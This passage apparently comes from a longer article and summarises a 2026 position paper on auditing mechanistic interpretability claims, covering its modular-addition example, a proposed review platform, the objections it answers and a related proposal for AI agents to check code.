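*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper on how the field should check its claims, published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez are among its co-authors. Lan and colleagues argue that people who work on medical AI or autonomous systems cannot rely on interpretability findings without an agreed way to audit them. Much of the useful checking already happens in forum comments, social media threads and private messages, where it is hard to find and easy to lose, and researchers get little credit for it.

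Their main example concerns small networks that learned group operations, which include modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave contradictory peer-reviewed accounts of how these networks work. Wu and colleagues (2025) later found that each account was partly right and that the two could not be compared because their methods differed. The example is close to the work on addition, and it suggests that researchers can disagree even about small models trained on simple tasks.

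Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can attach criticisms, replications, negative results and partial results to a paper at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Software would record which claims depend on which evidence and warn people following a claim if an assumption behind it turned out to be false. On such a platform, a researcher could settle the follow-up's doubtful answer to 555+446 by posting one run of the model.

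One of the paper's sample guidelines, drawn from the addition project, is that a model learns a sub-task only if the sub-task improves predictions in at least some cases. The paper gives Base add as the example. Make carry fits this rule less well, as it does the jigsaw analogy.

Lan and colleagues answer several objections, including the worry that standards would restrict research in a young and fast-changing field. They reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that general methods such as activation patching are likely to last. They also warn that passing a checklist does not prove a study is right.

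The harder problem is recruiting active users for the platform, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet done. They suggest public reviewing portfolios and credit for partial contributions, but these probably would not compete with the rewards for publishing new papers. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) instead proposes that AI agents check a study's code and data as well as its text. Quirke and Barez's study would suit that approach because its experiments are quick to run and its code is public.
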